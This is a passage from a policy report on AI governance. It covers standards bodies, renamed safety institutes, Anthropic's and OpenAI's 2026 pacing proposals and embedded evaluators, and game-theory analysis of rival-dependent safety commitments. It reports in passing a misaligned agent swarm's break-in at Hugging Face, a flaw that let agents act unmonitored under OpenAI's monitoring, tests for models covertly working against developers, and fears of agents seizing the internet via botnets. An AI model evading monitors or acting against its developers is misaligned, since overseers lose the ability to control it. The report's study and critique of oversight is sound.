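| Others | 29 | 20 per cent |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, while most European companies had one. The list is incomplete because it depends on people advertising their membership. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts.

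The Commission, however, has cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 sent its members in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, because the non-company share in the first would rise from 45 to 62 per cent if its consultants had described themselves as independent. The questionnaire results are on a closed platform, so outsiders can't check how consultants answered or how many people replied.

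Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. National bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who supported the same view and turned out to have the same manager. Civil society had two of the British committee's 89 members. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed. An official on one national committee said that at most five people actually write the standards.

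Companies pay fees to national bodies to take part, and experts usually cover their own travel. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, but they have no vote. Their grants, which cover standards of every kind, average between €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The Commission says this funding covers most of their costs. Small Business Standards also leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, so large companies do not hold all the important positions.

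CEN and CENELEC replied to the criticism in an annex to the Commission's answer to the Ombudsman. They said that their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, but that anyone can comment during the enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They did not explain in the annex whom the experts represent.

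Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the conflict-of-interest and transparency rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules would exclude AI companies and lose their expertise. This is a good argument only against banning members with an interest, because publishing members' employers would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission replied that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

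### NIST and the renamed institutes

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so political pressure on it is easier to see. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. That would narrow the harms the framework prompts organisations to consider, but each organisation would still set its own tolerance for risk.

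NIST also houses the institute that tests advanced AI models for the US government. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was to keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

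Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Both institutes kept among their priorities the severe risks that most company frameworks cover. Discrimination is no longer a priority for the British institute, or in the EU's code of practice. Before the change, neither institute could block a release, so the change did not free developers from any binding control. But an institute that also has to promote its country's industry may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about a domestic company.

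### Standards for the most capable models

The European standards under development cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to its code of practice instead.

The companies have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as setting capability thresholds and testing models against them. The reports give developers a common vocabulary and could make their frameworks more alike. They may also gain some legal weight, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use industry best practices as well as formal standards. But the forum's members write the reports, and the forum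 does not certify companies or punish them for ignoring its advice.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance, like NIST's, and covers AI help with weapons, loss of control over AI, data security and harmful content. The second version added principles for grading risks.

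TC260 has also shown that a standard can require a measurable result. Under its February 2024 requirements for generative AI services, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions that it should not answer. The test mainly covers prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert the state, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a biological weapon.

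## Shared proposals to slow development in 2026

None of these standards limits how quickly a company may develop more capable models. In the second half of 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading companies called for such limits. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and on 30 November the leaders of each company published a proposal for slowing development.

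### From "pause" to "pace"

Anthropic had already suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties for intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reported that the company believed all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

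In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz collected reactions to it in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes. He compared pacing to keeping the brakes working and not fitting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver could turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

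On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

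He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to study current models. This is a good answer to the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the time, but it holds only if companies spend the time on safety and not on preparing a larger model.

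Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter to the later steps because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't verify that its rivals have also slowed down. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

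Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

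Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR now does for OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company says it will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, if an assessment requires it.

Independent evaluators must hold no shares in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally. The six also do not share their work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which gives them a reason to be lenient if they want to be chosen again.

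METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what the company removed. Readers then know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves, as with METR's November publications on Anthropic.

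Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has placed SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

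### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

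OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The pilot showed that even brief access can uncover serious flaws, but outsiders had little means of checking whether OpenAI had fixed them.

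OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
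| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is undecided |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally; a further eight weeks planned for early 2027 |

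In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms under which Apollo will test four claims. Two of these are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which improves on the summer's terms. OpenAI can also restrict access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

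The rules on talking to OpenAI's staff are much tighter than those at Anthropic. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm about a model, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might still not learn what the engineer said.

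Apollo must also involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same report (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

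Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused it of walking back Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Former employees may have a grievance, but the published terms support their complaint, since they require permission to talk to OpenAI staff and few employees need that to talk to their colleagues.

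Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task Amodei had given embedded evaluators. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope. A dispute like the one over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex would probably fall outside all four assessments.

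Goodfire's independence is also in question because it will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that helps a company improve its models is still in a weaker position to criticise them.

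### Two proposals on one day

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

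They want to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage, records the probability it assigned to each next word (strictly, each fragment of text), and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

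Perplexity suits this purpose in that it falls gradually as models improve, whereas a test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass. But two scores are comparable only if the testers use the same text and account for differences in how the models split it into fragments. A model could also score well because it saw the text in training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of ability that was dangerous at Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders want to use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

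The main question at the first threshold would be whether a developer can monitor its model reliably, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this part of OpenAI's proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's post does not set a perplexity value for the first threshold, specify a test of monitoring or name anyone to judge the results. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

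*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The most specific part of the plan would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

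| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How capable models become relative to people | How soon a new model can help build the next |
| How to measure it | Perplexity, with other evaluations | Days of waiting for a model that advances the frontier |
| What a company needs in order to proceed | Evidence of sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitoring | The end of the waiting period, unless an agency extends it |
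| Who would set the rule | Developers together, though society must answer the question of how far AI should exceed people | Congress |

These proposals could lead to opposite results. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model on 1 March. If it can monitor the model well, OpenAI's proposal would let it use the model immediately to build a more capable one, while Amodei's speed limit would make it wait until at least 30 April. If it can't, OpenAI's proposal would stop it from passing the next threshold until it can, while Amodei's would let it proceed after the waiting period unless the agency stepped in.

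Amodei's other principles might fill that gap, since an audited risk assessment could reveal poor monitoring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits but suspects that a determined company could game any risk assessment legislators specified. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law. The two proposals would work better together, because a waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model and a safeguards test defines what they have to decide.

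### What Anthropic and OpenAI have already given up

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research, with an exemption for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 120 days, it could use each one for research for 106 days before finishing the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would have 30 to 60 days. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents the company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

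Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and says he will extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though we can't judge how serious those issues were from the number alone. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the news, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

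OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training in September, and it has now also published figures on its models' perplexity over time, which it considers commercially sensitive. But it has not set a limit for its own models while it waits for others to agree on one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They don't make this promise conditional on anyone else's agreement, but without a test for losing control, an outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

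### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the US government

Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Hassabis had handed the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks to the *Financial Times* at the end of November suggested that he did not want to slow down. He said that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the recent leap in Google's models. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes him as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

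Kavukcuoglu also said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of the danger of losing control. This is close to Amodei's stated aim, but a company can keep people in charge and still develop AI as fast as those people allow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding some of their models. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu attributed only part of the progress to self-improvement and gave no figures. The interview therefore doesn't establish how close Google is to the automation Amodei fears.

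Musk's three words did not commit xAI to any policy. xAI and Meta both signed the White House Accord, but it sets no limit on the pace of development.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", but his administration has promoted independent evaluation as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. Amodei instead wants evaluators to verify that companies have slowed down. Support for outside evaluation is therefore poor evidence that people agree on how fast AI should develop.

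Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluation practices have partly converged, since both companies now let outsiders examine unreleased models and publish some conclusions the companies might dislike. Their stated aims on the pace of development have also converged, and each has accepted some delay, but they don't apply a common limit. Google's leaders share the concern about losing control but haven't accepted a comparable delay.

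### Whether shared rules would protect the leading companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also criticized Amodei for discussing how to align AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* made a related accusation in September, calling Amodei's first essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly through technological barriers and regulation.

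The suspicion predates the essays. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. Albergotti replied that Anthropic's leaders seemed to mean what they said. But a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it, so the better test is whom the rule would restrict.

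Amodei's plan does better on that test than Le Pogam suggests. A waiting period only for frontier models would affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first and exempt most start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the new rules. A company looking mainly for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The plan could still help the leaders against a start-up that was catching up, because the start-up would face the same rules with less money to survive the wait.

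Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, proposed a stricter test. He argued that a company that really wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its best model for frontier research whenever that model leads the field, and give everyone else access to it. Howard opposes a slowdown and made the suggestion to expose what he saw as Anthropic's inconsistency. Anthropic's current rules only partly meet this test. The company now waits 14 days before using a new model for this research, but it has also paused general releases, so it may then use a model that outsiders cannot. Pausing releases is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it increases the imbalance in access that worries Howard.

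OpenAI's thresholds would be less likely to entrench the leading developer, because that developer would reach each threshold first and rivals could catch up while it improved its safeguards.

Competition law is a more practical obstacle. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a private agreement to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. His second essay offers a way around this, because companies that all wait 60 days to obey a statute are not colluding, and neither is a company that delays a model on its own.

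OpenAI's leaders want developers to cooperate on common standards while still competing, but they don't explain how this would comply with antitrust law. Agreeing on how to calculate perplexity should be fairly safe legally, since competitors often develop technical standards together. Agreeing not to train any model past a certain perplexity would be much closer to restricting output, and would probably need a law or explicit government approval.

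## Why commitments that depend on rivals can weaken together

Altman's and Amodei's proposals would work only if rival developers took part, and many existing safety frameworks also depend on what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines thirteen frameworks: the twelve that METR compared and one from Shanghai AI Lab. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, allow some comparison with competitors' models. Microsoft, for example, considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including models with downloadable weights. Such comparisons can be sensible for one company and still let safeguards decline across the industry.

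### Greed and fear

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep or relax their safeguards. The invented scores below combine everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding a disaster. Higher scores are better.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A relaxes its safeguards** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

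If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by relaxing them. If B relaxes its safeguards, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by relaxing them. Whatever B does, A gains a point by relaxing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and get 2 each, though they would have had 3 each if neither had relaxed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Better information doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Even if an auditor proves to A that B has kept its safeguards, A still does better by relaxing its own. Keeping them would become the better choice if relaxing them brought a penalty of more than one point, whether from a regulator, a court or customers.

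Now suppose that both companies worry more about a disaster, so that neither wants to relax if the other doesn't.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| **A relaxes its safeguards** | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If A expects B to keep its safeguards, A prefers to keep its own, because doing so scores 4 rather than 3. A relaxes its safeguards only if it fears that B will do so. This is an assurance game, and credible evidence about the other company can solve it. With these scores, A should keep its safeguards if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

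The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will keep their safeguards. If company A has four rivals, and each is independently 80 per cent likely to keep its safeguards, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent. If one careless rival is enough to undo the benefit of the others' safeguards, A relaxes its own even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

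Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pause commitment fit an assurance game, since it says it would support stricter safeguards if the whole industry adopted them. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could truthfully say the same, because it too would rather everyone kept their safeguards than nobody did. Outside evaluators would help only in an assurance game, while a large enough penalty would work in either game, provided someone could detect a breach.

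Developers also face this choice again with each new model. If B will relax as soon as A does, A gains one point now but gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round. A rival-dependent clause can therefore act as a deterrent, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The deterrent fails if B can't see what A has done, or if A expects its next model to give it a lasting lead, which would make later rounds matter little. It is also an odd deterrent because B would punish A by exposing the public to more danger.

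### Three rules for following rivals

The effect of a rival-dependent clause depends on exactly what it permits. In an invented example, three companies have models with a 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Nobody can measure the real chances so precisely.

A rule might let each company exceed the risk level of its riskiest rival by 0.2 percentage points, on the grounds that such a small increase hardly matters. If the riskiest rival is at 1.0 per cent, the safest company can move to 1.2. The next can then move to 1.4 and the last to 1.6, after which the first can move again. The risk level can keep rising without any company breaking the rule.

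**A company may take no more risk than its riskiest rival.** The two safer companies may rise to 1.0 per cent, but no company may go higher unless a riskier one enters the market. All of them may then rise to the newcomer's level.

Each company could commit to matching a rival's better safeguards when the cost is similar. If the safest company's methods would cost the others about as much as they cost it, all three move to 0.2 per cent. If the methods would cost the others much more, nothing changes.

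| Rule | Each company's risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Slightly more than the riskiest rival | 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 per cent after one move each | 4.1 per cent and rising |
| No more than the riskiest rival | 1.0 per cent each | 3.0 per cent |
| Match better safeguards | 0.2 per cent each | 0.6 per cent |

The table assumes that companies judge one another's risks correctly, use all the freedom a rule gives them, and create risks independent of one another. Real companies might choose to stay well below a limit.

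Anthropic justified its old exception on the grounds that it would increase risk only slightly. That exception could have allowed the first kind of drift. OpenAI's clause is closer to the second rule but slightly stricter, because OpenAI must stay safer than the rival it is responding to. Anthropic's newer promise to try to match better safeguards resembles the third. Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it.

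Mistakes can make the second rule have the same effect as the first. If each company overestimates the risk from its riskiest rival by a tenth, one may raise its own risk from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, the next to 1.21, and so on. Such mistakes are likely. As Williams and colleagues point out, a company must establish both that another developer's model has passed a threshold and that its safeguards are weaker, but developers keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to underrate its rivals' safeguards.

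A limit can also be tied to good practice instead of to the worst competitor. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Small additions and the total

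If five companies each create an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 per cent, which leaves a total risk of about 4.9 per cent. The total would be lower if the same flaw caused all the failures, and close to 1 per cent if they always happened together. It would be higher if the models made one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code after escaping.

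The risk each company adds also looks smaller as the total risk grows. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers that are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 96 per cent with any two of them and 99.2 per cent with all three. The third could therefore claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, although it would be extremely dangerous on its own.

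The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If successive models carry risks of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 per cent, the third adds only 0.2 percentage points relative to the second, but 1.4 relative to a world without such models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which comparison they are making. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. This would happen if each company could add a fixed proportion of the existing risk rather than a fixed amount. If each added 20 per cent, a risk of 1.0 per cent would grow to 6.2 per cent after ten steps.

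Marginal risk still has legitimate uses. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain advice, blocking the same advice in another model may achieve little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this case for models with open weights, but adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, since later training can weaken a model's protections. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. However, it warns against counting models that rivals have yet to release, since each company might then be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

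Even when a rival's unsafe model is already on sale, a second one usually adds risk. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the danger from malicious users to stay the same:

- Malicious users know that the rival's model will help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

Weakening a famous chatbot's safeguards could make a terrorist attack possible even if an obscure competitor already answers the same questions, because the terrorist may not know that it does. The added risk is clearer for accidents, since more people receive harmful medical advice if two companies let their chatbots give it than if only one does.

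A company's rivals' conduct might also be a poor defence in court. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

### The case for following rivals

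The best defence of clauses that depend on rivals is Anthropic's argument that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has raised a similar concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

The strength of this defence depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose only the leading company's models can cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 2 per cent if the leader is careful and 6 per cent if it is careless. If the careful company keeps going and has an even chance of leading, the overall risk is 4 per cent. If it pauses, its careless rival leads and the risk rises to 6 per cent.

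The benefit of continuing shrinks if the careful company has to relax its safeguards to keep up. If its own risk rises to 5 per cent, the overall risk is 5.5 per cent, only slightly lower than if it stops. If both companies' models are dangerous regardless of who leads, stopping is safer. With independent risks of 2 and 6 per cent, the overall risk is 7.9 per cent if the careful company continues and 6 per cent if it stops.

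The defence is therefore strongest for a race to build a system that would give its owner decisive power. It is weaker for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which a model in second place can also provide. It also relies on each company's view of itself, so if every developer thinks it is the careful one, all will conclude they must keep going.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think an exception for rivals gives a company that wants to avoid a pause a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. They also think a pause by Anthropic could have shown that the company took the danger seriously and prompted others to act. The two-company example leaves out this possible benefit.

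### Imitation, professions and outside pressure

Companies can become more alike even without clauses about rivals. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three forces that make organisations resemble one another. Organisations imitate others when they are unsure what to do. Professionals with similar training carry the same norms from one employer to another. Governments or other powerful bodies pressure organisations to adopt the same practices.

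All three forces plausibly shaped AI safety frameworks. Williams and Freund say many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Researchers at METR and the Frontier Model Forum developed a common vocabulary, and the Seoul pledge and later laws required companies to publish a framework. None of these forces necessarily makes the frameworks stricter. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying its Risk Reports.

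The political scientist David Vogel explained when trade makes rules stricter and when it makes them looser. In his best-known example of trade making rules stricter, California set strict limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers built cleaner cars because they didn't want to lose such a large market. Having paid for the cleaner design, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. He contrasted this with Delaware, which attracts company registrations with business-friendly law and so puts pressure on other states to loosen theirs. Trade tightens rules most effectively when a large, rich market sets strict rules for the product itself, because sellers must then meet them or stay out.

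The EU's AI Act could have a similar effect, because a developer that sells one model worldwide may find it easier to build that model to European requirements. The effect on written commitments is weaker, since a company can write one framework for European regulators and keep a looser policy for everything else. A large buyer can also press developers for looser limits, as the Pentagon did when it demanded models it could use for all lawful purposes.

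### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry is a test of whether informal pressure is enough. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required continuing reductions in waste, for example, but each company set its own target and assessed its own progress.

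The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the association's power to punish members, as it limits AI developers that might want to enforce a shared slowdown.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The records covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that companies had to report spilling in smaller amounts, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit.

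They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit and compared this with its actual emissions. Members might run larger plants or make dirtier products than non-members, so comparing raw totals would have been misleading.

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, well known or more polluting than similar firms. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after the programme began, but members did not speed up.

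Membership may not have caused the slower improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

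King and Lenox thought the programme might have worked as a "smoke screen" that let a company join, look as responsible as the best members and then make less effort. Shared norms, embarrassment at meetings and exchanges of good practice did not seem strong enough to prevent this.

They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run. Political scientist Joseph Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. Twice, the institute showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

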